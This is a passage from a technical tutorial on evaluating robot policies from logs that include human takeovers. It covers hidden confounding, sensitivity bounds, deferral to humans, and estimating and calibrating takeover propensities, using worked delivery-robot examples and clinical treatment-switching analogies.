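The simplest cure is to record the pedestrian, and this works even if the robot will never be able to see one. A street camera could do it, or a person who labels the video afterwards. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, study this situation, in which the log contains a variable that the deployed policy can't use. The right weight leaves the variable out of the numerator but keeps it in the denominator:

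π(a | s) / b(a | s, u)

At the crossing, a "go" gets a weight of 0.8/0.26 = 3.08 with a pedestrian present and 0.8/0.74 = 1.08 without one. The estimate is then 0.08 whether or not the operator's actions depend on the pedestrian, provided that the denominator is right and the operator sometimes allows a "go" with a pedestrian present. Kim and colleagues warn that discarding variables that won't be available in deployment is common and generally gives the wrong value.

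Their method also estimates how much the robot loses by not having the variable. The best policy that can't see pedestrians always waits and earns 0.4. A robot that could see them would wait for pedestrians, go otherwise, and earn 0.88. A sensor that detects pedestrians is therefore worth up to 0.48 per crossing.

### The same-action test

Even if nobody recorded the pedestrian, we can use the takeover flag to detect that something is missing from the recorded state. Under the premises above, the reward for an action in a given state has the same distribution whoever was in control. We can check this by comparing rewards for the same action in the same state under each controller, which doesn't require weights or a model of the gate. At the crossing, the robot's "go" actions have an average reward of 0.86. The original operator's "go" actions average −2.46 because a pedestrian was present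 at 69% of them. If ignorability held and the actions were identical, the two averages would differ only by chance.

Huber and Kueck (2022), in *Testing the identification of causal effects in observational data*, provide the theory for a test that uses a "suspected instrument", a variable that is related to the treatment and may also be related to the outcome in other ways. Here the executed action is the treatment and the takeover flag is the suspected instrument. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the outcome is independent of the instrument given the treatment and the recorded variables if and only if the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment and neither the instrument nor the treatment shares a hidden cause with the outcome.

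Gutman and colleagues say that no test based on data can establish ignorability. This is compatible with Huber and Kueck's paper, which relies on an additional variable and some causal assumptions. One assumption is that the outcome can't influence the takeover flag. This can fail in a log with long time steps. If the robot goes, a car brakes hard, and the operator then takes over within the same step, the outcome (a near miss) caused the takeover.

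A failed test doesn't show which premise is false. Huber and Kueck applied theirs to US census data on whether having more children affects how much mothers work, using the sexes of the first two children as the suspected instrument. The test failed, so either the instrument was invalid, hidden factors affected both family size and work, or both. In a takeover log, the test could fail because of a hidden pedestrian or because the operator drives differently when going.

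The comparison should cover the reward and the next state, but not the total return for the rest of the trip. An operator who has just taken over will probably keep control for several steps, so later rewards can differ between the two groups even if the gate is ignorable.

### What a pass leaves open

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Huber and Kueck assume that separate influences never cancel exactly, but they could at the crossing. Takeovers make pedestrians more common among the operator's steps, while the operator's caution makes pedestrians rarer among the operator's "go" actions. If the operator goes 25% of the time on a clear road and 0.3% of the time with a pedestrian present, the operator's "go" actions average 0.86, the same as the robot's. The log then passes the test, but the estimated value is still 0.77 instead of 0.08.

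An exact match would be a coincidence, but in a small log the test can miss a difference when the match is close. For the operator who never goes with a pedestrian present, "go" actions average 1.00, against 0.86 for the robot's, so there is a real difference to detect. But that operator goes only about 20 times in 1,000 visits. Even if pedestrians were as common at those 20 steps as at the robot's, there would be a 58% chance of seeing none. The test is therefore good at detecting a careless operator but much worse at detecting a careful one, whose log is more misleading.

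Averaging can also hide violations. If the operator's "go" looks worse than the robot's at busy crossings and better at quiet ones, the overall difference may be close to zero. Huber and Kueck suggest using half of the data to find groups of cases where the difference looks large and the other half to test those groups. Alternatively, they suggest testing the average squared difference, since squared differences can't cancel out.

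The test also cannot be run where the operator always takes over, or never chooses "go" after taking over, because there are no cases to compare. These are often the dangerous situations. *Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024) extends the approach to sequences of treatments, with a suspected instrument for each. A takeover log could supply these instruments because it has a flag at every step.

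### Bounds on the value

If the pedestrian can't be recorded, we can still ask how wrong the estimate could be. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how much a hidden factor can change the odds of an action:

1/Γ ≤ odds of b(a | s, u) / odds of b(a | s) ≤ Γ

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and a large Γ means that the recorded variables don't contain enough information to explain the decision. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so at the crossing the odds of "go" are 0.644/0.356 = 1.81 overall and 0.26/0.74 = 0.35 with a pedestrian present. Their ratio is about 5.1, so Γ has to be at least that large for the model to include the truth.

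Ordinarily, each logged "go" stands for 1/0.644 = 1.55 visits to the crossing. The model allows it to stand for as many as 1 + Γ · (1/0.644 − 1) visits, which is 2.1 for Γ = 2 and 3.8 for Γ = 5.1. To find the lowest possible value, we give this maximum weight to every logged "go" that received the worst reward, −4, and reduce the weight on the others so that the total stays the same. To find the highest value, we do the reverse.

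| Γ | Lowest value of the agent alone | Highest value | What the lowest value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | The ordinary weighted estimate |
| 1.3 | 0.52 | 0.58 | The agent may be worse alone than under supervision |
| 2.4 | 0.40 | 0.62 | The agent may be no better than one that always waits |
| About 5.1 | 0.08 | 0.65 | The true value |

The conclusion that the robot does better without its supervisor therefore collapses if hidden information can shift the odds by as little as 30%.

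The log alone does not determine Γ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice to policymakers' prior beliefs, and Hess and colleagues mention domain knowledge or rules of thumb based on data. For a delivery robot, someone could label the pedestrians in a few hundred video clips and calculate the odds directly. Another sensible check is to delete a recorded variable, such as the colour of the light, and see how much the odds change. If the log omits something operators know that is as important as the light, Γ should be at least as large as that change.

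These bounds have a serious weakness for takeover logs, because they only reweight outcomes that the log contains. Suppose the operator takes over every time there is a pedestrian and then always waits. Every logged "go" has a reward of 1, the estimate is 0.88, and the bounds are also 0.88 for any Γ. The true value is still 0.08. A finite Γ requires that "go" sometimes happens with a pedestrian present, and a perfect supervisor prevents this.

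One alternative is to assume the worst about everything the log doesn't show. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the video game Pong to show why this might be necessary. An expert player sends the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner that watches the expert but can't see the opponent overestimates the value of centre shots. When the logged action differs from the one being evaluated, their method, Causal DQN, assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state, and it doesn't use Γ. In twelve Atari games with parts of the screen hidden from the learner, it consistently did better than standard deep Q-learning.

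At the crossing, this kind of caution leads to the wrong action. With −4 as the lowest possible reward, the bound for "go" is 0.644 × 0.60 + 0.356 × (−4) = −1.04. The bound for "wait" is 0.356 × 0.4 + 0.644 × (−4) = −2.43. Both bounds are valid, but a robot that chose the action with the higher bound would always go, even though waiting is better. "Go" has the higher bound because the log contains more of it. Knowing that the reward for waiting is never negative would fix this, because it would raise the bound for "wait" to 0.14.

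### Hidden influence over many decisions

Over a delivery with several crossings, the total error depends heavily on how long the hidden factor lasts. If a new pedestrian may appear independently at each of ten crossings, the errors add up, and the estimate for the trip is 5.6 instead of 0.8.

A factor that lasts for the whole trip is more dangerous. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which the actions have no effect at all. A hidden coin toss determines whether the outcome is 1 or 0, and it also makes action 1 somewhat more likely at every decision when the outcome will be 1. Suppose Γ = 2, which here means that the odds of action 1 are twice as high when the outcome will be 1 as when it will be 0. After one decision, importance weighting values action 1 at 0.59 instead of 0.5. After ten decisions, episodes that consist entirely of action 1 are 32 times as likely when the outcome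 is 1 as when it is 0. The estimated value of always choosing action 1 is then 32/33 = 0.97, although its true value is still 0.5.

(This Γ compares two hidden situations with each other, whereas the marginal model compares one hidden situation with the average. At the crossing, the first kind is 8.1 and the second is 5.1, so a value chosen for one model shouldn't go into the other.)

Much tighter bounds are possible if the hidden factor affects only one decision, at a known time. Namkoong and colleagues simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Unrecorded illnesses affected whether doctors gave antibiotics on arrival, and after that they followed recorded measurements. With a true Γ of 5, the method could show that giving antibiotics was the better policy for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound could do so only up to 1.75. When every decision may be confounded,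 the bounds stop being informative at a Γ of about 1.5, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

Every supervised step in a trip is confounded, not just the takeover, because the operator is watching throughout and leaving the robot in control is itself a sign that the road looked clear. A model with a single confounded decision fits better when the operator decides at the depot whether to drive the whole route by hand.

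Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow a hidden factor to have influence at every step. The factor can be a fixed trait or a new random draw each time, but past actions can't influence it. Under this restriction, they obtain the tightest possible bounds on the long-run average reward for a given Γ. Without some restriction of this kind, they argue, the bounds might have to widen exponentially with the number of steps. Pedestrians who arrive at random satisfy the restriction, but a pedestrian who steps out because the robot hesitated violates it.

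Liao and colleagues try to avoid bounds by using additional variables, either instruments, which affect the action but don't directly affect the outcome, or proxies, which are imperfect traces of the hidden factor. For the robot, the staff roster might serve as an instrument and street noise as a proxy for pedestrians. Such variables can identify the exact value, but each requires its own assumptions. For example, the roster would not be a valid instrument if the best operators always worked at rush hour.

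### Handing the decision to the human

When the bounds don't show which action is better, a robot could leave the choice to someone who can see more. In *When to Act and When to Ask*, Ghoummaid and Shalit learn policies that either recommend an action or defer to a human expert, using the marginal sensitivity model to allow for hidden confounders. *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the probability of deferring depend on how much the actions' bounds overlap.

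At the crossing, "wait" has a value of 0.4. With Γ = 5.1, the value of "go" is between 0 and 0.71, so the robot should probably defer. With Γ = 2, it is between 0.45 and 0.67, all of which is above 0.4, so the robot would drive on. Deferral therefore protects against hidden pedestrians only if whoever chose Γ made it large enough to allow for them.

What the human does with the decision also matters. The careful operator earns 0.52 on average when deciding every time, which beats always waiting. The original operator, who goes 20% of the time with or without a pedestrian, earns only 0.32. That operator knows about the pedestrian but uses the knowledge only to decide whether to take over, not whether to go.

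### The takeover as information

The decision to take over reveals what the original operator knew, so that knowledge can still be used. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes policies that consider an agent's initial intention before choosing its action. The intention can carry information about hidden conditions that is missing from the recorded state. In the book's setting the agent reasons about its own intended action, but for a supervised robot the useful intention is the human's.

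Consider a policy under which the robot waits if the operator signals a wish to take over, whatever the operator would have done next, and goes if there is no signal. A signal comes on 26% of visits, so the policy's expected reward is 0.26 × 0.4 + 0.74 × 0.86 = 0.74, compared with 0.53 for the present system and 0.4 for the best policy that ignores the operator. The 0.86 is the average reward for the robot's logged "go" actions. It is exactly right for a robot that goes only when the operator has no objection, although it was far too high as an estimate for a robot on its own.

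Bareinboim and colleagues also discuss a trade-off between good decisions and autonomy. At the crossing, the policy that uses the operator's input needs an operator watching every time. Without the operator, the robot's reward is at most 0.4 unless it learns to detect pedestrians itself.

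## Estimating the probability of a takeover

The steps an agent controlled give a biased picture of how it would do alone, because people tend to leave it in control where they expect it to cope. Those steps therefore contain too many easy situations and too few hard ones. We can correct the mix with the takeover propensity, the probability of a takeover given the recorded variables, as long as no unrecorded reason for the takeover also affects the outcome. The robot's software sometimes specifies this probability, but usually we have to estimate it.

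### Weighting by the probability of no takeover

Suppose 80% of the robot's steps are in safe states, where the operator takes over with probability 0.05 and the agent would earn an average reward of 0.9. The other 20% are in risky states, where the operator takes over with probability 0.8 and the agent would earn an average of 0.2. Suppose also that takeovers don't change how often each kind of state occurs. Without takeovers, the agent would average 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

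Out of 1,000 steps, the agent keeps control on 760 safe ones and 40 risky ones. The average over these 800 steps is (760 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.2)/800 = 0.865, which is too high.

Weighting each agent-controlled step by 1/(1 − g(s)) corrects for the steps lost to takeovers. A safe step then counts 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 times and a risky step 1/0.2 = 5 times. The 760 safe steps count as 800 and the 40 risky steps as 200, so the weighted average is 0.76.

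This method is importance weighting with the human's steps left out. In state s, the agent is in control and takes action a with probability (1 − g(s))·π(a | s). Dividing π(a | s) by that probability gives a weight of 1/(1 − g(s)). The weight contains neither π nor h, so the method works even if nobody saved the agent's action probabilities or the human's driving is hard to model. However, it discards any information about rewards in the human's steps.

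The correction also depends entirely on g. If we estimate the risky gate as 0.6 instead of 0.8, each risky step counts only 2.5 times, so the 40 risky steps count as 100. If we normalise the weights by dividing them by their sum, the estimate is (800 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.2)/900 = 0.82, and more than half of the original error remains.

If the supervisor reacts to proposals, the propensity must take the proposal as an input, and the weight becomes 1/(1 − I(s, a)). With the veto gate at the crossing, the agent keeps control and takes "go" on 40% of all steps and "wait" on 20%. The weights are 2 for "go" and 1 for "wait", so the estimate is 0.4 × 2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.88, which is correct. Using the overall takeover rate of 0.4 for both actions gives 0.80.

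For a whole delivery, we can cut the record at the first takeover and multiply the weights of the steps before it. We then need only the probability that the human takes control from the agent, not how long they keep it or what they do with it. But the product of the weights grows quickly. Three risky steps in a row without a takeover have a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008, so a delivery that contains them gets a weight of at least 125.

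### The same problem in clinical trials

Biostatisticians know this method as inverse probability of censoring weighting. In many cancer trials, patients in the control group may switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse. To estimate how the control group would have done without switching, analysts end each switcher's record at the switch (censoring) and give more weight to similar patients who haven't switched. The switch corresponds to a takeover, and the control treatment to the agent acting alone.

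*Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* describes the result as a "pseudo-population" in which censoring no longer depends on the recorded characteristics. It lists five assumptions: no unmeasured confounding, positivity, consistency, a correct model and no measurement error. Positivity is the statistical term for coverage. *Adjusting for switches to multiple treatments* explains that here it means no patient is certain to switch.

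Researchers usually can't check such an analysis, because they don't know what would have happened without the switches. *A cautionary tale* (Latimer, Dewdney and Campioni, 2024) describes a case where the answer is roughly known. In a trial of panitumumab for colorectal cancer, 176 of the 232 control patients switched to the drug. The unadjusted hazard ratio, which compares the death rate on the drug with the rate in the control group, was 0.97, or almost no benefit. A trial of a similar drug that didn't allow switching, and a genetic comparison within the panitumumab trial, indicated a true ratio of 0.76 to 0.77. Weighting to adjust for the switches gave a similar estimate of 0.75.

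The method was less reliable in the genetic subgroup that can benefit from the drug. Few control patients in this subgroup who had not switched lived beyond four months, so a few people had to represent many. One patient's weight was 14.4, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 1.09. An earlier simulation study by Latimer and others found substantial bias when the largest weight exceeded 10% of the number of patients in the group. If the same threshold applies to robots, a weight of 125 would require at least 1,250 deliveries.

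*Statistical Methods to Adjust for Treatment Switching in Real‐World Clinical Studies* mentions stabilisation, normalisation and truncation as remedies for extreme weights. Truncation caps the weights. In the example above, capping the risky weight at 3 would make the estimate less variable but move it from 0.76 to 0.81, back towards the unweighted figure.

### Gates written in code

If software decides when to switch, we can look the propensity up. The value rule in TS2C, the teacher-student method of Xue and colleagues, is

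g(s) = 1 if V_T(s) − Σₐ π(a | s)·Q_T(s, a) > ε, and 0 otherwise

V_T and Q_T are the teacher's value estimates, and ε is the loss the teacher tolerates. Anyone who has saved these estimates and the student's policy can recompute every decision exactly.

But g is always 0 or 1, so knowing it doesn't make up for the missing coverage. If such a gate took over in every risky state, the agent's own steps would average 0.9, and no weighting of those steps could give 0.76.

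Designers can avoid most of this estimation by making the choice of controller partly random. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a scheduler that gives control of a robot arm either to the policy being trained or to one of two automatic helpers. During training, the scheduler sometimes chooses at random among the available controllers, so each has a known chance of selection. Over five tasks, the human intervention rate averaged 54% with HIL-SERL, in which a person does all the correcting, and 0.77% with the scheduler, so most of the propensities were available from the software. The remaining human takeovers are safety overrides, however, which probably happen in the riskiest states, where the weights matter most.

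### Thresholds with and without noise

The simplest model of a human gate is a threshold. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the supervisor considers some combinations of state and action "good enough", takes over as soon as the robot leaves that set, and steers it back in. In the paper's simulations, the supervisor takes over when the cost of the robot's action exceeds a limit, which is low for an aggressive supervisor and high for a passive one. This model makes the probability of a takeover either 0 or 1 in every situation, but real people are less consistent.

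Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, add noise:

g = β if Q_ref(s, a_h) > Q_ref(s, a) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here a is the robot's action, a_h is the action the supervisor would take, and Q_ref gives the values the supervisor uses to judge both. Luo and colleagues keep these values separate from the supervisor's own policy because spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. They suggest a β of about 0.95. In practice they use a relative threshold, α·Q_ref(s, a_h) > Q_ref(s, a), with α around 0.97. The supervisor then takes over with probability 0.95 when the robot's action is more than 3% worse than their own, and with probability 0.05 otherwise.

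The noise also keeps every single-step weight at or below 20, because the agent always has at least a 5% chance of control. The relative threshold fails when values are negative. If both actions are worth −1, then 0.97 × (−1) is greater than −1, so the supervisor nearly always takes over even though the robot is doing exactly what they would do.

Q_ref must also reflect the supervisor's own values. At the crossing, no action is better than "go" according to the rewards, so this rule would give "go" proposals a takeover probability of only 5%, but the veto operator rejects half of them. A log of rewards therefore can't supply Q_ref unless the supervisor agrees with the rewards.

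Luo and colleagues also simulate supervisors who intervene at random, but even then the probability of a takeover changes from step to step. For a takeover rate of about 30%, they draw the start of the next takeover uniformly from the next ten steps. If they make one draw after each handback, the probability of a takeover is 1/10 at the first step, 1/9 at the second if none has happened yet, and 1 at the tenth. The agent would then never act for ten steps in a row, so the log would contain no data on how it behaves over a run that long.

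### A probit model with a mental model of the robot

*MILE* replaces the threshold with a smooth curve and adds the supervisor's expectations. The human has an action a in mind, drawn from h, and takes over with probability

P(z = 1 | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − Σₐ′ π̂(a′ | s)·Q(s, a′) − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so this is a probit model. The constant c is the effort of taking over. π̂ is the supervisor's mental model of the robot, the probability they assign to each action it might take. The formula uses π̂ because the supervisor has to decide before seeing what the robot does. Averaging over the actions the supervisor might have in mind gives the gate, g(s) = Σₐ h(a | s)·P(z = 1 | s, a).

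We don't need to know Q to use this formula. *MILE* assumes that the human chooses each action with a probability h(a | s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), so Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln h(a | s) − ln h(a′ | s). Therefore h, π̂ and c determine the gate.

At the crossing, the operator waits 80% of the time and goes 20%, so under this assumption waiting is worth ln 4 = 1.39 more than going. Suppose the operator expects the robot to go 80% of the time. An operator who has "wait" in mind thinks it better than the robot's expected action by 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11, while one who has "go" in mind thinks it worse by 0.28. If taking over required no effort (c = 0), the operator would do it on 77% of steps. The rate falls to 45% with c = 1 and to 25% with c = 1.62, which is the rate of the state-only gate.

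This model also implies that takeovers rarely lead to "go", because an operator who has "go" in mind has little reason to take over from a robot that usually goes. With c = 1.62, only 2% of takeovers would lead to "go", not 20%. But *MILE*'s formula for the human's action multiplies h by the overall takeover probability, as if the action and the takeover were independent. In the mixture policy, this would make b(go) 0.65 instead of 0.61.

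*MILE* fits the model by training one neural network for the human's policy and another for the mental model, using both the takeovers and the steps where nobody intervened. With simulated supervisors and only 15 episodes of data, it produced better robot policies than a baseline that predicted interventions with a plain neural network. However, the simulated supervisors followed *MILE*'s own intervention model, so this result shows that the model's structure helps when it matches how supervisors actually intervene.

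A plain classifier, such as a logistic regression or a neural network that predicts z from the recorded variables, assumes less about why people intervene. Its inputs must include who had control at the previous step and, because people take time to react, the last few states and proposals. Spencer and colleagues, for instance, treat the 15 steps before a takeover as bad, since their robot has usually been heading for trouble for that long.

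### What people did in an experiment

The models above all assume that a takeover depends on how good the robot's action is at that moment. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this assumption. Eight people experienced in remote control each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks as it learned. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 trajectories and 200,000 transitions. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task and used its values, Q* and V*, as a benchmark.

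People tended to take over after V* had plateaued or fallen. For all eight participants, progress, measured as the change in V* over the preceding steps, was lower before takeovers than elsewhere. They do not seem to have been reacting to single bad actions, because the quality of the robot's action relative to the best available was nearly identical whether or not they took over.

The corrections were often poor. The human's action was better than the robot's, as measured by Q*, in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before. We therefore can't compute the gate by putting the true values into the threshold and probit formulas. These results don't quite refute the models, though, because the models concern what the supervisor believes, and supervisors can be wrong.

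The finding needs to be tested on delivery robots before it is applied to them, for two reasons. First, participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to make progress. If their instructions told them to use those criteria, the instructions produced part of the result. Second, a simulated arm that drops a can harms nobody, but the operator of a delivery robot at a crossing has to react to sudden danger, and one bad action may be enough reason to take over.

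Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into the progress rule described earlier and compared it with two other models on data they had not used for fitting. In the table, "flagged" steps are those where the model predicts a takeover. Precision is the share of flagged steps on which people did take over, and recall is the share of takeovers that the model flagged. The last three columns are calculated from precision, recall and the share of all steps on which people took over (8.4%, inferred from the random model's precision). The last row is added for comparison.

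| Model | Precision | Recall | Steps flagged | Takeover rate on unflagged steps | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 29% | 4.6% | 0.27 |
| Poor action | 0.114 | 0.449 | 33% | 6.9% | 0.18 |
| Random, at people's own rate | 0.084 | 0.084 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 0.08 |
| Flag every step | 0.084 | 1 | 100% | (none) | 0.15 |

The progress rule is the best of these, but it doesn't separate the steps very sharply. It divides them into one group with a takeover probability of 17.5% and another with 4.6%. The corresponding weights are 1.21 and 1.05, so the correction at a single step is small.

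The poor-action model, which follows the idea behind *RLIF*, separates them even less. Its two groups have takeover rates of 11% and 7%, whereas Luo and colleagues use 95% and 5% in their simulations.

About 40,000 of the 200,000 transitions in the study were interventions, or 20%, which doesn't match the base rate of 8.4%. The two figures must count different things or come from different mixes of data. Anyone estimating a propensity has to resolve this discrepancy first, because the probability that a takeover starts at a step can be much lower than the probability that the human is in control.

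### Why tuning for F1 doesn't give probabilities

F1, the last column in the table, combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Teegavarapu and colleagues chose the progress rule's threshold and time window to maximize F1. Accuracy would have been a poor measure to maximize, because a model that never predicts a takeover would be right on about 92% of steps but useless for simulating a supervisor.

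F1 depends only on which steps the model flags. If we halve every predicted probability and also halve the cutoff for flagging, F1 stays the same, although the original and halved probabilities can't both be right.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) shows that the best cutoff for F1 never exceeds 0.5. According to *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019), it equals half the best achievable F1 (the paper's own score is already half of the usual F1). If 0.27 were the best achievable F1, the ideal rule would flag every step with a takeover probability above about 14%. A flag would then mean that a takeover is more likely than usual, but still improbable. This explains why the progress rule flags 29% of steps although people took over on only 8.4%.

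*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* proves that when a model has no information and gives every step the same score, flagging every step maximises F1. In this data, that would give an F1 of 0.15, almost twice the random model's and not far below the poor-action model's 0.18.

We can turn the flags into propensities by measuring the takeover rates on flagged and unflagged steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues similarly set the rule's two probabilities from the rates they observed. Treating a flag as a near-certain takeover would be a mistake, because at a probability of 0.9 the weight would be 10 instead of 1.21.

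### Calibration

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 20% happen 20% of the time. A simple check is to sort new steps into groups by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with its takeover rate. Fitting the model with a loss that is lowest on average when the probabilities are correct also helps. *MILE* uses cross-entropy, which is −ln p when a takeover happens and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't, where p is the predicted probability of a takeover. If takeovers happen on 17.5% of a group of steps, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.175.

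Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) show in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* how much calibration can matter. In a simulated navigation task of 15 steps, an average error of only 0.06 in the behaviour policy's probabilities could put the estimated value off by more than 50%. Small errors compound because the weights from each step are multiplied together. If the true probability of an action is 0.6 and the model estimates 0.54, each step's weight is 11% too high, and after 15 such steps the product is almost five times too high.

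They also modelled how doctors treat sepsis. The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual treatment probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Severity of illness | Logistic regression | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Highest | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The neural network was often overconfident and did worst for the sickest patients, for whom there was least data. The nearest-neighbour model, which counts what doctors did for the most similar patients, did much better, though the comparison favours it somewhat because Raghu and colleagues also used nearest neighbours to work out the "actual" probabilities. It also gave better value estimates, with a mean squared error of 2.0 to 2.5 against 4.0 to 4.7 for the neural network. This difference disappeared when the researchers added a model of future rewards to the estimator.

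The robot's equivalent of the sickest patients is the risky state, which has few agent-controlled steps, each with a large weight. A gate model therefore has to be calibrated separately within groups of states where the agent would do better or worse, not just on average. In the example with safe and risky states, takeovers happen on 20% of steps overall. A model that predicts 20% for every step passes the calibration check perfectly, but it gives every step the same weight, so the estimate stays at 0.865.

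### Estimating the gate from the same log

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that an estimated propensity is often better than the true one if the estimate comes from the same data as the rewards.

Suppose that in 1,000 steps the agent keeps control on only 30 of the 200 risky ones, instead of the expected 40. With the true weight of 5, those 30 steps count as 150, and the normalised estimate is 0.79. The observed frequency of agent control is 30/200, which gives a weight of 6.67. The 30 steps then count as 200, the actual number of risky steps, and the estimate is 0.76. Estimating the weight from the same log corrects for chance variation in that log, which neither the true probability nor an estimate from a different log can do.

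Hanna and colleagues prove that such an estimator is biased in finite samples but converges to the right value if the model can represent the true behaviour policy. In large samples, its variance is no higher than with the true probabilities. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*. Using observed frequencies is equivalent to adding a prediction of the reward and weighting only the prediction's error. They also show that letting the estimated policy depend on more of the past reduces the large-sample variance further, even when the real policy depends only on the current state, but increases bias in small samples. This reduction disappears if the estimator already contains a correct model of future rewards, and the variance rises for methods that weight by how often each policy visits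 a state.

A model that is too flexible can leave the estimate uncorrected. For example, a neural network that memorises the log predicts every takeover in it perfectly. It gives a takeover probability of 0 to every step the agent controlled, so every weight is 1 and the estimate is back at 0.865. Hanna and colleagues recommend using separate validation data to guard against such overfitting, but they also found that the model that predicts best on validation data doesn't always give the best value estimate.

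### Choosing variables and allowing for different supervisors

Latimer and colleagues worked with a cancer specialist to identify characteristics that affect both switching and survival, rather than choosing variables for how well they predicted switching. In the robot's case, including a variable that affects only the takeover can do harm.

Suppose two operators each supervise half of the risky steps, and one takes over 65% of the time and the other 95%. If both see the same traffic, the estimate is right on average whether it uses the average propensity of 0.8 or each operator's own propensity. But separate propensities produce weights of 2.9 and 20 instead of 5. This raises the average squared weight per risky step from 5 to 11.4, which makes the estimate less reliable for no benefit.

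The result changes if the stricter operator works on a busier route. Suppose the agent would earn 0.1 in risky states on that route and 0.3 on the easier one. Most of the risky steps that the agent controls now come from the easier route, so weighting them all by 5 gives an average of 0.275 instead of 0.2. Here the model needs the operator's identity, or at least the route, as an input. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues find that in their simplest case the extra variables reduce the error only if they are related to the reward.

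How much supervisors differ is still largely unknown. Spencer and colleagues leave differences between experts, and trust, to future work. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) reports large variation between trials with real people, and for that reason also uses neural networks as stand-ins. Teegavarapu and colleagues fit one set of parameters to all eight participants and all three tasks, so that their rule will carry over to new tasks. Shared parameters suit a simulator, but a single rate would be a poor estimate of the propensity, because the human intervention rate under HIL-SERL in Lin and colleagues' experiments ranged from 39% for moving a ring to 77% for folding a towel.

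### Rare takeovers

When takeovers are rare, people often rebalance the data before fitting a classifier, for example by repeating the takeover steps until they make up half of the data. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that rebalancing made logistic regression models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare event, without making them any better at ranking cases. The overestimation was worse for rarer events.

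In the example with safe and risky states, takeovers make up 20% of steps, so balancing the two classes in the classifier's training data multiplies the predicted odds of a takeover by 4. The predicted propensity rises from 0.05 to 0.17 in safe states and from 0.8 to 0.94 in risky states. A risky step then gets a weight of 17 instead of 5, and the estimated value falls from 0.76 to 0.60. Dividing the predicted odds by 4 restores the original propensities. The same correction is necessary if the classifier learns from training batches that contain extra human steps, as HIL-SERL's do.

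When takeovers are rare, a small error in the estimated propensity has little effect on the weight of a single step. If the true propensity is 0.01 and we estimate 0.02, the weight changes by about 1%. But errors accumulate on a long trip. A delivery of 500 steps with a propensity of 0.01 at each has a 0.7% chance of no takeover, so a delivery without one gets a weight of about 150. If we estimate 0.012 instead, the weight is about 420. Normalising the weights removes the error if all trips are alike, but not if some are longer or riskier than others.

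### Changing trust

The propensity can also change during recording. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* finds that its agents need fewer interventions as they improve. Yin and colleagues track the change with the fraction of steps the operator controlled over the last five episodes. This fraction is easy to compute, but it doesn't separate changes in the robot from changes in the person.

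A fitted gate model can help to separate them. Suppose the model from the first example predicts 200 takeovers in the next 1,000 steps, given the states that came up, and the operator takes over only 150 times. If each step were an independent draw, the count would typically be within about 8 of the prediction. The mix of states can't explain the gap, because the prediction allows for it, so the operator's rule has probably changed. (When operators keep control for a while, we should count the starts of takeovers, because successive steps under human control are not independent.)

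In the probit model, the gate depends on what the operator expects the robot to do, so the takeover rate can change even if the robot stays the same. At the crossing, the takeover rate is 25% when the operator expects the robot to go on 80% of steps, and it falls to 14% if they come to believe that it goes on only 50%. The rate can also stay the same after the robot becomes more cautious, because the operator's beliefs may lag behind the robot's behaviour.

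An average propensity for the whole log is then wrong in the same way as it was for the two operators. If the operator came to trust the agent more over months in which the traffic also got easier, the agent-controlled steps come mostly from the easy months. We can include the date in the model or refit the model for each period, but each separate fit then has fewer takeovers to learn from.

Another option is to test the robot's ability directly from time to time. Lin and colleagues periodically reserve a stretch of steps during which the automatic helpers cannot intervene. The robot passes if it makes enough progress without straying too far from a demonstrated path. The stretch gets longer after several passes and shorter after a safety failure. A human can still interrupt at any moment, so the propensity doesn't fall to zero. For a delivery robot, an operator could agree not to take over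 at some randomly chosen crossings unless there is danger. This would add agent-controlled steps with modest weights in situations where the operator would otherwise take over out of habit.

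## How a wrong gate model biases value estimates

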